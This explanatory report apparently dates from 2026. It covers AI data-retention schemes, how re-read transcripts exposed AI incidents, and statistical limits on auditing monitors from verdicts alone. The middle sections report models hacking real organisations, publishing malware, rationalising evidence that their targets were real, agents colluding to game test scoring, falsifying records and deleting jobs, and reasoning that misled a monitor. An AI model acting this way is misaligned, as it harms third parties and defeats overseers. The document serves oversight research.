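Anthropic's hosted service for running AI agents does not work under the ZDR form of EFS, or when a customer has turned off Anthropic's human review. The service keeps session transcripts until the customer deletes them, and these would have been useful to anyone investigating an agent's behaviour later. A customer that needs EFS has to run its agents some other way and arrange its own record-keeping.

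Because EFS was not ready in September, Anthropic temporarily restored ZDR on its Fable models for eligible customers. The arrangement covers these customers' internal business applications, and some products built on Claude can extend it to their business customers. Anthropic can change or withdraw the arrangement, including in response to misuse.

Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributes the change to pushback from enterprise customers. The word "drops" overstates the change, because thirty-day retention is still the default on all Covered Models. Anthropic added Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to the list on 9 November.

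### How far the systems had spread by December 2026

Convective reports that OpenAI began rolling out PSP in phases on 22 September. The promised white paper also appeared. By late November, OpenAI's developer documentation cited an appendix to the paper, listed ZDR with PSP as an available control, and included a setup guide for it. The system is for approved business customers and doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans.

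By early December, Anthropic listed EFS as one of three data arrangements that it "now offers" for its API. Access is still limited. Customers apply through a form on Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* page and may not get a place. It is unclear how many customers use either system.

This makes evidence harder to find later. Content from a business conversation with Fable 5.2 in December 2026 might be with Anthropic, with a cloud company such as Amazon or Google, in the customer's own storage, or nowhere. The model name in a log isn't enough to tell which, so a record that keeps only the verdict would be more useful if it also included that day's retention arrangement.

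### Who can reopen a verdict?

The table compares the 30-day rule with the versions of PSP and EFS that give the customer the most control.

| Question | 30-day rule | PSP with ZDR | EFS with all three options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the content? | Anthropic, or the cloud provider on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud | The customer | The customer |
| Who holds the keys? | The company storing the content, unless an eligible customer adds its own key | OpenAI has a key, but it is not enough if the customer adds its own | The customer |
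| What does the provider see when something is flagged? | Approved reviewers can read the content | The alert's category and severity | The flag goes to the customer, and Anthropic's staff do not review the content |
| Who can reopen a verdict? | Anthropic's approved reviewers, and the customer if it kept a copy | The customer, and OpenAI if the customer shares the content | The customer, and Anthropic if the customer shares the content |
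| What if the customer deletes the content? | The stored copy remains for at least 30 days | OpenAI has no copy, although its rules forbid deletion within 30 days | Anthropic has no copy in its own storage |
| What if the customer is the suspect? | Anthropic can investigate content it holds without the customer's help | OpenAI can withdraw ZDR after written notice and read content flagged from then on | Unclear |

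Under an arrangement called Safety Retention, OpenAI can make a model ineligible for zero data retention for a specific customer if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI may then keep the content that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read it. But OpenAI gives the customer written notice first, so a guilty customer has time to change its behaviour or move to another provider. The arrangement also appears to cover only later conversations, so the customer would still control the records of the ones that made OpenAI suspicious.

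It is less clear what Anthropic could do under EFS. According to its documentation, the company may keep flagged content for up to two years "regardless of arrangement". If that includes EFS, Anthropic could preserve evidence against a suspected customer, but that would be hard to reconcile with the documentation's statement that the safety data goes to the customer's own storage.

### What customer custody preserves

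For an examiner, customer custody is clearly better than plain ZDR because the content survives for a while and people with the necessary clearance can read it. Those people may also judge a flag better than the AI company's reviewers would. Suppose a monitor flags a bank employee for asking Claude how to break into a payment server. This would look like an attack to an outsider, but the bank's security team could look up the employee's name and find that the bank had hired them to test that server.

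Customers can also connect a flag to records that an AI provider never receives, such as building access logs or the employee's other work that day. These records make it easier to establish what happened, particularly when someone has stolen an employee's password. In that case the customer is the victim and has good reason to investigate properly.

Customer custody also spreads the privacy risk. A thief who broke into a provider's archive could read many customers' secrets, but under PSP or EFS the thief would have to break into each customer's storage separately. Without PSP or EFS, some of these customers would have either ZDR with no stored evidence or no access to the model.

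These advantages depend on the customer reviewing the alerts. Help Net Security points out that a company that adopts EFS has to staff the alert queue itself. A large bank can do that, but a small clinic may have nobody to read the alerts before the content expires. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia similarly argues that, in OpenAI's system, ZDR moves the burden of forensic work without removing it. Gogia adds that PSP is a way to detect abuse, and that OpenAI never presented it as a forensic record for businesses.

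### What the provider can no longer check

The main drawback is that the provider can't check its own monitor for mistakes without the customer's help. OpenAI learns that PSP has raised an alert, but can compare the alert with the content only if the customer chooses to share it. Customers have a reason to share content to appeal a false alarm, but much less reason to send OpenAI proof that their employee broke the rules or to report a violation that the monitor missed.

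Appeals therefore give a poor estimate of precision. Suppose PSP raises 1,000 alerts, and customers appeal against 60 and share the content. OpenAI finds that 50 of the 60 were false alarms. Based on the appeals alone, the monitor's precision could be anywhere from 1%, if it was wrong about all the other 940, to 95%, if it was right about all of them.

It also becomes hard to compare customers. Suppose an upgrade causes the monitor to mistake a routine security scan for an attack, and 40 banks each receive three false alarms in a month. Each bank investigates, closes its three cases and has little reason to suspect a general fault. OpenAI could see that banks had triggered 120 alerts, but could not tell from the alert categories whether its monitor was faulty or somebody was attacking banks. An outside auditor who wanted to read the content would need permission from all 40 banks.

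The same problem affects investigations of misaligned models. If an agent ignores an instruction to stop, the customer may have the transcript, but the people who know how the model was trained and can run experiments on it work for the provider. They would need the transcript to work out what happened. They would also want to know whether the agent did something similar elsewhere, which a single customer cannot tell them.

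In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the team that builds OpenAI's infrastructure for privacy-preserving safeguards, lists appeals and incidents among the challenges of such safeguards.

Providers could recover some of the information they lose through deletion by asking customers to report review results without the text. For example, a bank's reviewers would judge a random sample of flagged and unflagged exchanges each month, then send OpenAI or Anthropic the number of errors in each category and the monitor's version. The provider could add up the counts from many customers and see whether errors jumped after an upgrade. But a company judging its own employees may be inclined to call a borderline case harmless. To check the reviewers' judgments, the provider or an independent auditor would still need to read some of the exchanges before the customer deleted them.

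## What has re-reading old transcripts revealed?

AI companies also hold transcripts that no customer contract covers, because they come from the companies' own tests or from paid contractors. Twice in 2026, Anthropic re-examined such transcripts and found problems that nobody had noticed at the time. OpenAI let outside researchers read the transcripts of an attack by its own agents. Because the text survived in each case, we can compare what people learned from it with what the verdicts alone would have shown.

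### Anthropic's search of its cybersecurity tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 23 July, Anthropic began checking whether Claude had done anything similar during its own cybersecurity evaluations, which test how well a model can attack computer systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By 24 July, it had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

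All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment of an outside partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In a fifth, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. Fifteen real systems installed it before PyPI removed it, and Claude used login details from one of them to enter a security company's systems. In the sixth, an internal research model broke into a third organisation's web application, but stopped when it worked out the target was real.

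The earliest of these runs took place in April. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, so the company could not have relied on victims to report them.

Anthropic's monitors had not flagged the six runs either. Anthropic had been watching some high-risk evaluations in real time, but *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. A record that kept only verdicts would therefore have held either no entry for these runs or, presumably, an entry with no flag, and an examiner could not have told them apart from the other 141,000.

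### The transcripts that the first search missed

The July search was incomplete because the AI agent that Anthropic relied on to search the transcripts overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that these runs contained a fourth incident. It dated from January, so it had gone unnoticed for about seven months, longer than the 30 days for which the company keeps most business content.

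In that run, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to abort the task, but another misconfiguration made the command fail. The model tried to give up seven more times. It also broke into a third party's machine, changed settings there and read one person's personal information. Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than about the other three, largely because the model had tried to stop. The verdict would have been "unauthorised access" whether or not it had made those attempts.

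The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training exercises, the logs of subagents (agents that another agent starts) and evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, with signs of internet access such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

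The search found the four known incidents again, which is a small test of how well it works, but four cases are too few to prove much. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about once in sixteen attempts. The known cases may also be easier to find than most, since earlier searches found them. If Anthropic keeps the transcripts, it can repeat the search with a better model.

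### Why Anthropic changed its judgement

In July, Anthropic described the three incidents as "closer to" an operational failure than an alignment failure. Claude had often written in its reasoning that the internet it had reached was a simulation, and Anthropic considered that belief arguably reasonable because the prompt had ruled out internet access.

By 9 September, Anthropic still regarded the misconfiguration as the immediate cause, but it now also saw two forms of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. The other was recklessness in pursuing the task. Anthropic acknowledged that in July it had relied too heavily on the model's own statements about its beliefs.

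Experiments on the old transcripts led to this change. In one, researchers showed the results of each action in the Mythos 5 run, one at a time and without context, to separate copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly reached that judgment in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. Mythos 5 could therefore recognise a real system, but rarely did so during the attack.

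The researchers also edited the evidence at chosen points in the transcript and restarted the model from there. When they strengthened the signs of a real internet at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with the attack about as often as before. The model always gave up its original route to publishing the package only when the researchers inserted a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet. It still looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22% of those replays.

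Opus 4.7, by contrast, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. When researchers added a registration record showing an established business, its behaviour hardly changed. When they added a notice that access was not permitted, the share of replays in which it engaged with the target fell from about 69% to 23%. A verdict-only record would have listed both incidents as unauthorised access, without showing that one model had explained away the evidence that its target was real and the other had never checked whether it had permission.

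These experiments needed the full transcript rather than a verdict or short summary, because restarting a run at its 67th action requires the 66 before it. They also needed the original model. If a company keeps a transcript but deletes the model, it can read about the behaviour but can't test what caused it.

The results have weaknesses. Edited replays don't perfectly reproduce the original environment, the researchers relied heavily on AI models to classify thousands of outputs, and the researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can analyse it, and has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. The initial eight-week agreement, which can be extended, gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential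 information.

### Newer monitors on old transcripts

Anthropic also used the surviving transcripts to test monitors that did not exist or were not running at the time. The table shows how they performed on the three incidents reported in July.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New live monitor for escapes from test environments | Caught | Caught | Caught |
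| Cyber classifiers used on customer traffic | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Classifier that blocks dangerous actions in Claude Code, a programming tool | Caught (66% of actions blocked) | Caught (55% blocked) | Mostly missed (7% blocked) |
| Offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards | Missed (about 1% of actions flagged) | Caught (about 50% flagged) | Caught |

The offline monitor, an AI model, missed the incident that worried Anthropic most. Mythos 5's reasoning misled the monitor by repeatedly describing the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

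Hiding the reasoning from the monitor is not a complete solution, though. The monitor probably caught the internal research model's incident only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it in its reasoning. Someone with only the verdicts could have seen that the monitor flagged one run and not the other, but not that the reasoning had helped in one case and hurt in the other.

The cyber classifiers probably achieved their perfect result because the instructions describe a hacking exercise. They were triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and would flag harmless exercises for the same reason. Anthropic does not use them in these evaluations because they raise so many flags. If Anthropic had run them in the background without blocking anything, a record of only their verdicts would probably have shown flags on most of the hacking exercises, with nothing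 to distinguish the six harmful runs.

### Eleven months without biological-weapons classifiers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, disclosed a fault in the monitoring. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on any traffic from the contractors who give feedback on Anthropic's models' answers. Most of these contractors could also hold open-ended conversations with the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the scale at roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, and many of those vendors had weak screening.

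The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It turned off blocking and also the logging of flags. A verdict-only record of those eleven months would have contained no flags, and anyone who assumed the classifiers were running would have concluded that 133 million exchanges were harmless.

Some of the contractors were red-teamers, whose job is to provoke harmful answers, so a working classifier should have flagged them often. A careful examiner might have discovered the fault from their accounts, but those accounts would not have shown whether anyone had exploited it.

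To find that out, Anthropic had a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message people had sent during the period for harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have served either legitimate or harmful purposes, but no clear misuse.

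Knowing who had written each transcript was enough to explain 95% of the flags. For the other 62 flags, the category and account alone would have left each contractor under suspicion, so staff had to read the text to clear them.

Reviewers can't learn what Sonnet 5 missed by reading only the transcripts it flagged. As a partial check, they could count how many of the deliberately harmful requests in the red-teaming sessions it flagged. But red-teamers might write differently from someone with a real interest in weapons, so a good result on their requests would be only moderately reassuring.

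Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the risk to the public, partly because most of the conversations were short. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, explains that serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated conversations over weeks, not a few exchanges. This part of the argument depends less on the text of the conversations, because a log can preserve their length and timing after the text is gone.

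The discovery also led Anthropic to revise its February rating of the risk from its models, which had not considered the contractor platforms. It had rated the risk as very low, and now rates the risk at that time as low. The Next Web reports that the company also now thinks it more likely that it has other undiscovered faults of this kind.

### The investigation at OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face, which had prompted Anthropic's search, also led to an outside investigation. OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined how the agents had behaved and why (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

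They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July. Their two main sources were a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each with the actions and unedited reasoning of a single agent. OpenAI invited them back for the second visit to clear up questions about how it had put the data together, and for the third to give them a more complete set of transcripts.

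The extra time let Wijk and colleagues correct at least one mistake. They had taken "PHASEONE", which appeared throughout the messages, for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, and usually referred to one that had organised much of the joint work. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received assignments that originated with that agent.

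Some evidence was still missing. The agents had used other message boards, and the data left out a small fraction of their communication and activity. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training or a later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. Agents had also made small-scale falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated.

The transcripts were extremely long, so the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published report and allowed at most thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say so, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that they were wary of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected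 some drafting decisions.

The transcripts were good enough to determine the agents' motive. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how their test was scored, not to steal the answers. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of a flaw in the test, and they were looking for a way to pass anyway. They knew the attack went beyond their assignment.

With only one verdict per run, an examiner could have counted hundreds of violations in the same few days and might have guessed that they were connected. But the examiner could not have learned from the verdicts that one agent was handing out work to others, or distinguished an attempt to steal answers from an attempt to understand the scoring. OpenAI would have had less reason to look for impossible tasks in the test.

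### An incident without a transcript

Anthropic's risk report includes another incident in which the evidence had never existed. The security blog's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* recounts that an employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started subagents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs that were running or waiting on the cluster. People discovered the problem because the jobs were gone.

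Anthropic believes the subagent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it can't confirm this because no monitoring record exists. Much like an examiner who has a record of only the verdict, the company knows the outcome and has a plausible explanation but can't rule out a worse one.

### METR's October review

Keeping transcripts doesn't help outsiders who can't see them. The same risk report describes the monitors that check how Anthropic's own employees use its models. These monitors cover all the reasoning output from the most common agent software but as little as 0.02% of some other traffic, and researchers review about 50 cases a week. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the step that filters out false alarms reduces them by a factor of about 185, but also discarded most of the correct detections in two of the company's tests. The blogger doubts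 that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour, since it found the hacking incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR staff members Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, with the report's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards. They had access to the internal version of the report, and examples withheld from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

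Anthropic kept specific weaknesses of its monitors out of the public version so that they would not end up in search engines or in the training data of future models, which might exploit them. But it may have withheld too much. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had Mythos 5 review a draft, and that the model wrote that the company had removed an entire incident that was among the most informative about alignment, when it could have included an abridged account.

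Even METR's view was limited, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report. They call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or cut any part of it, but made no cuts. At OpenAI, by contrast, METR's investigators could read more than a thousand transcripts and draw their own conclusions about how the agents had behaved. The agreement for investigating Anthropic's hacking incidents provides for similar access.

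### Why customer content is different

All of these transcripts came from tests, training, contractors or staff, so they don't prove that AI companies must keep their customers' content. A typical evaluation transcript records a model attacking a fictional company and contains little or nothing about real people. The transcripts of the hacking incidents are an exception, because Claude had copied real users' data into them. Customers have much more reason to expect privacy than contractors, who know they are producing material for an AI company. Under the GDPR, that expectation counts against keeping customers' conversations.

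In the hacking incidents, Anthropic had told the models to carry out a cyberattack and had switched off the safeguards that protect its public products. It considers the same behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

These cases are even harder to apply to customers because harmful runs are so rare. In its July search, Anthropic found six among 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If it had kept only a random 1% of the transcripts, there would have been about a 6% chance of keeping any of the six. That sample might be large enough to measure a monitor's error rate, but it would probably have missed all three incidents.

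An AI company can keep almost every transcript of its own tests without intruding on anyone's privacy. Keeping every customer conversation for the same purpose would face the objections the EU's Court of Justice raised to Meta's unlimited storage. To justify it, a company would have to show that similar incidents happen in customer traffic and that less intrusive methods would not catch them. The new live monitor is one such method, since it stops an agent during the run without needing an archive. But Anthropic needed the saved transcripts of the July incidents to check that the monitor would have caught them.

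## What can be worked out from the verdicts alone?

After a company deletes the transcripts, an examiner can still count the verdicts. The log gives the number of interactions and flags, and perhaps the scores. Epidemiologists have long worked with similar records, since they often have thousands of test results and no certain way to find out who was ill. Their methods also work for AI monitors, but most need information that the log doesn't contain.

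### One equation, three unknowns

Every flag is either correct or a false alarm. Adding the two together gives the flag-rate equation, which Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive for medical tests:

*f* = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *a*

Here *f* is the flag rate, the share of all interactions that the monitor flags. The prevalence, *p*, is the share of all interactions that are real violations. The sensitivity, *s*, is the share of violations that the monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate, *a*, is the share of harmless interactions that it flags. So *p* × *s* is the share of all interactions that are correctly flagged, and (1 − *p*) × *a* is the share that are false alarms.

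A verdict-only record contains *f* but not the other three values, and one equation can't determine three unknowns. Suppose a monitor reads one million interactions and flags 2,000 of them, so *f* is 0.2%. The table shows three situations that would all produce this log.

| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real violations | 1,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Violations flagged | 900 | 1,500 | 900 |
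| False alarms | 1,100 | 500 | 1,100 |
| **Flags in the log** | **2,000** | **2,000** | **2,000** |
| Violations missed | 100 | 8,500 | 4,100 |
| Prevalence (*p*) | 0.1% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Sensitivity (*s*) | 90% | 15% | 18% |
| False-alarm rate (*a*) | 0.11% | 0.05% | 0.11% |
| Precision | 45% | 75% | 45% |

In case A, for example, the equation gives 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.0011, or about 0.002. More than half of the flags are wrong, even with a false-alarm rate of only 0.0011, because there are 999 harmless interactions for every violation.

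The company in case A has a good monitor that creates extra work for its reviewers. In case B, the monitor misses 85% of violations. The logs are identical. With a log of a billion interactions, the examiner would know *f* more precisely, but all three explanations would still fit.

Under flagged-only retention, a reviewer could read the 2,000 flagged interactions. Finding 1,500 real violations would point to case B, and finding 900 would rule it out. But the reviewer could not tell case A from case C, because the flagged interactions could be identical in both. The two cases differ in the 998,000 interactions that the monitor didn't flag, where about one in 10,000 is a violation in case A and one in 240 in case C. A large enough random sample of unflagged interactions would show which case was true.

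Precision as low as 45% is realistic. In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested four pairings of a mainstream AI agent monitor and a dataset, and found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms were false. False alarms often scored about the same as correct ones, so an examiner couldn't pick them out by score. Yan and colleagues trained a model to rank the alarms most likely to be false, but it needs the monitor's internal numerical representation of each run, which ordinary logs don't include. Their figures come from 510 alarms on benchmark datasets. Violations are probably much rarer in live traffic, where a monitor with the same error rates would have lower precision.

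### What appeals add

After flagged content is deleted, a company may still have the results of appeals, which reviewers decided while they could read the text. Anthropic (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans for January to June 2026. That is roughly one appeal for every 29 bans, and about 10.6% of the appeals succeeded.

As in the earlier example of appeals against OpenAI's alerts, these figures leave a wide range of possible error rates. If the appeals were a random sample of all bans, about 1.2 million bans would have been mistakes. If everyone Anthropic wrongly banned had appealed and won, only 42,000 bans, or 0.4%, would have been mistakes. Neither assumption is realistic. People who know they did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal, which would make 10.6% too high as an estimate for all bans. But it could also be too low, because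 some innocent users will just switch to another chatbot, and the appeals may include many from guilty users with nothing to lose.

Anthropic also bans accounts for reasons other than monitored content, such as breaking its terms of service or using Claude from an unsupported region, so an overturned ban isn't always a monitor's false alarm.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts and overturned 1,700 bans after 52,000 appeals, a success rate for appeals of about 3%. In the first half of 2026, the number of bans rose almost eightfold and the success rate more than tripled. The company's monitors may have raised more false alarms, but its reviewers may also have become more lenient, or a different group of people may have appealed.

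Appeals also provide no information about missed violations. In case C, the 4,100 people whose violations were missed would have no reason to appeal, so the appeals could look exactly like those in case A.

### When the flag rate jumps

Verdicts are more useful for detecting a change. If a monitor normally flags about 2,000 interactions in every million, chance alone typically moves the count by about 45 (the square root of 2,000) in either direction, so a rise to 2,300 would almost certainly be a real change. This calculation assumes that the flags are independent. They aren't if one user sends hundreds of forbidden prompts, but you could see that from the account numbers in the log.

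The cause is harder to establish. Starting from case A, 300 extra flags could come from 333 more violations, of which the monitor caught 90%, or from 300 more false alarms after an upgrade. A company might also have changed the threshold, or replaced the model that answers users with one that writes more about dangerous subjects. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changes in the population from faults in the software that prepares the data, and points out that detecting a shift doesn't show how it affects the model's performance.

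The flag rate can also stay the same while the monitor gets much worse. Suppose users in case A discover a new way of phrasing forbidden requests and send 4,000 of them, and the monitor misses every one. This produces case C, where sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 18% but the log still contains 2,000 flags. A steady flag rate is therefore weak evidence that a monitor still works. *DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on moderating toxic content, notes that the opposite also happens, since a model's predictions can drift without any loss of performance.

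Metadata can narrow down the possible causes of a rise in the flag rate. If the rate rises for every customer in the hour when version 2.4 of the monitor replaces version 2.3, the upgrade is the most likely cause. A rise among new customers in one country suggests a change in the users. Scores can also help if the company kept them for unflagged interactions too. An upgrade might push all the scores up slightly, while a new group of attackers would more likely add some very high ones.

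If the monitor's scores were well calibrated, an examiner could estimate the number of violations by adding up the scores. If the 2,000 flagged interactions had an average score of 0.45 and the other 998,000 had an average of 0.0001, the estimates would be 900 violations among the flagged interactions and about 100 among the rest, as in case A. But a miscalibrated monitor could produce the same scores in case C. The method assumes good calibration, so an examiner who suspects miscalibration can't use it.

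*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves a more general limit. Nobody can estimate a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled data without assumptions about what kind of change has occurred. This is true even if the data survive, so the limit also applies to an examiner who has only the verdicts.

A search through years of logs will also find some jumps that occurred by chance. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) studied companies that use one AI model to grade the output of another and watch for a change in the grades. A common method is to repeat a standard significance test whenever a new result arrives. In Li's experiments, this raised a false alarm in 75% of the data streams where nothing had changed. An examiner should use a test designed for repeated checking, or decide in advance which dates to compare.

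Li also found a way to tell a change in the grader from a change in the product. The grader regularly re-grades a fixed set of items that people have already labelled, which is a form of seeded test. Since these items never change, only a change in the grader can move their grades. The method detected a change in the grader's version in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. A company has to start collecting these results before the grader changes, but it can keep them in the log after deleting its users' content.

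### Correcting the count when the error rates are known

If an examiner knows the monitor's sensitivity and false-alarm rate, only one unknown remains in the flag-rate equation. Solving for the prevalence gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which the epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

*p* = (*f* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*)

With a flag rate of 0.2%, a false-alarm rate of 0.11% and a sensitivity of 90%, the estimator gives a prevalence of 0.1%, as in case A. With a sensitivity of 18%, it gives 0.5%, as in case C. A reliable measurement of the sensitivity would be enough to tell these cases apart, even if none of the original text survived. But the estimate applies to the verdicts as a whole and doesn't identify which ones were wrong.

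The estimator is very sensitive to small errors in the false-alarm rate. Edwards and colleagues give the example of an HIV study in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive. A separate study of the test had found a sensitivity of 94.1% and a false-alarm rate of 3.1%. The corrected prevalence was 2.4%, less than half the original figure. But its standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mainly because the study of the test included only 32 people without HIV.

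The problem is worse for AI monitors, because violations are usually much rarer than HIV was in that study. Suppose reviewers in case A measure the false-alarm rate on 10,000 harmless conversations. They should expect 11 false alarms, but could easily find 5 or 17 by chance. If they found 5, they would estimate about 1,670 violations, and if they found 17, about 330, when the true number is 1,000. If they found more than 20, the estimate would be negative.

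*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI classifier to judge whether comments by two reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. The classifier had raised 3 false alarms in 94 test cases, or 3.2%, so the paper set the corrected estimate to zero whenever the classifier marked fewer than 3.2% of the pairs as similar. A monitor that flags 0.2% of interactions would always fall below such a limit, so 94 harmless conversations would be far too few to test it on.

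An examiner who doesn't know the exact error rates can try a range of plausible values, as Edwards and colleagues recommend. If the engineers are confident that the sensitivity was between 60% and 95% and the false-alarm rate between 0.05% and 0.15%, a log with 2,000 flags per million implies between about 530 and 2,500 violations per million. This would rule out cases B and C, but only if the engineers had good reasons for their confidence.

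The same correction has recently become popular for AI judges, models that grade other models' answers. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), Lee, Zeng and colleagues add confidence intervals that account for chance errors both in the graded answers and in the human-labelled examples used to measure the judge. In one example, about 200 labelled answers are enough for an interval narrower than 10 percentage points. An interval of that size is useful for an exam score but far too wide for measuring violations that make up 0.1% of traffic.

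Lee and colleagues also show that the correction still works when the proportion of right answers differs between the labelled examples and the data under study. An examiner could therefore apply error rates measured in one year to the logs of another. This requires the judge's errors to depend only on whether an answer is right, not, for instance, on which model wrote it.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that a judge's error rates on one model's answers can be badly wrong for another's. The paper measured judges by Youden's J, which is the sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate, so a perfect judge scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on the first model's answers but only 0.09 on the second's. Applying the error rates from one model to the other can even reverse a comparison, so that the corrected results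 rank the less accurate model higher with high confidence.

Error rates measured on one model's conversations may be misleading when applied to another model's logs. They may also be misleading if a monitor becomes miscalibrated in March and engineers use its January error rates to correct the April count. The Rogan-Gladen estimator can't detect this problem because it assumes that the error rates haven't changed.

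A log with no flags is an extreme case. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) examined an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automated quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch of tests, while human reviewers found 23 distinct defects. Zhang and colleagues explain that the Rogan-Gladen estimator can't recover the true defect rate from a check that never reports a defect.

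The check responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules. An AI judge also read the conversations and often noticed the defects, but its ratings had no effect on the final verdict. In a later set of 220 conversations, the check passed all of them, even though the judge had written notes about suspected bugs in 125. An examiner with only the final verdicts would have seen a perfect record, but the judge's notes would have shown that something was wrong. Companies could therefore consider keeping such notes along with the verdicts, although the notes may repeat part of what a user wrote.

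### Estimating errors from several monitors

If nobody measured the error rates, an examiner may be able to estimate them by comparing the verdicts of two or more monitors that read the same traffic. In 1980, Hui and Walter developed a method for doing this with medical tests. It requires two tests and two populations, and veterinary researchers still use it.

A company could apply the method to two monitors that each read all its consumer and business traffic. In each kind of traffic, an interaction falls into one of four groups: both monitors flagged it, only the first did, only the second did, or neither did. The four counts add up to a known total, so each kind of traffic provides three independent numbers, or six in all. There are also six unknowns: the sensitivity and false-alarm rate of each monitor, and the prevalence in each kind of traffic. The examiner can therefore solve for all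 of them. According to *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland*, three tests need only one population.

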